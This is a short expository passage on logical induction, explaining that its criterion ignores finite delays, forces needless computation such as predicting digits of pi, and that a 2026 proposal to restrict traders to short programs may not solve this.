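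Logical induction needs no oracle, because its algorithm is an ordinary program. Its criterion ignores any finite delay, so computation time doesn't matter in the limit. The criterion also requires much useless computation. A trader has time to compute the $n$th digit of π by day $n$, so a logical inductor must learn to predict the $n$th digit correctly by day $n$ for nearly every $n$, whether or not anyone needs these digits. The 2026 proposal suggests requiring the inductor to resist only traders with short programs. That might reduce the computation, but a short program can still be slow, and nothing would make the inductor favor useful calculations over useless ones.
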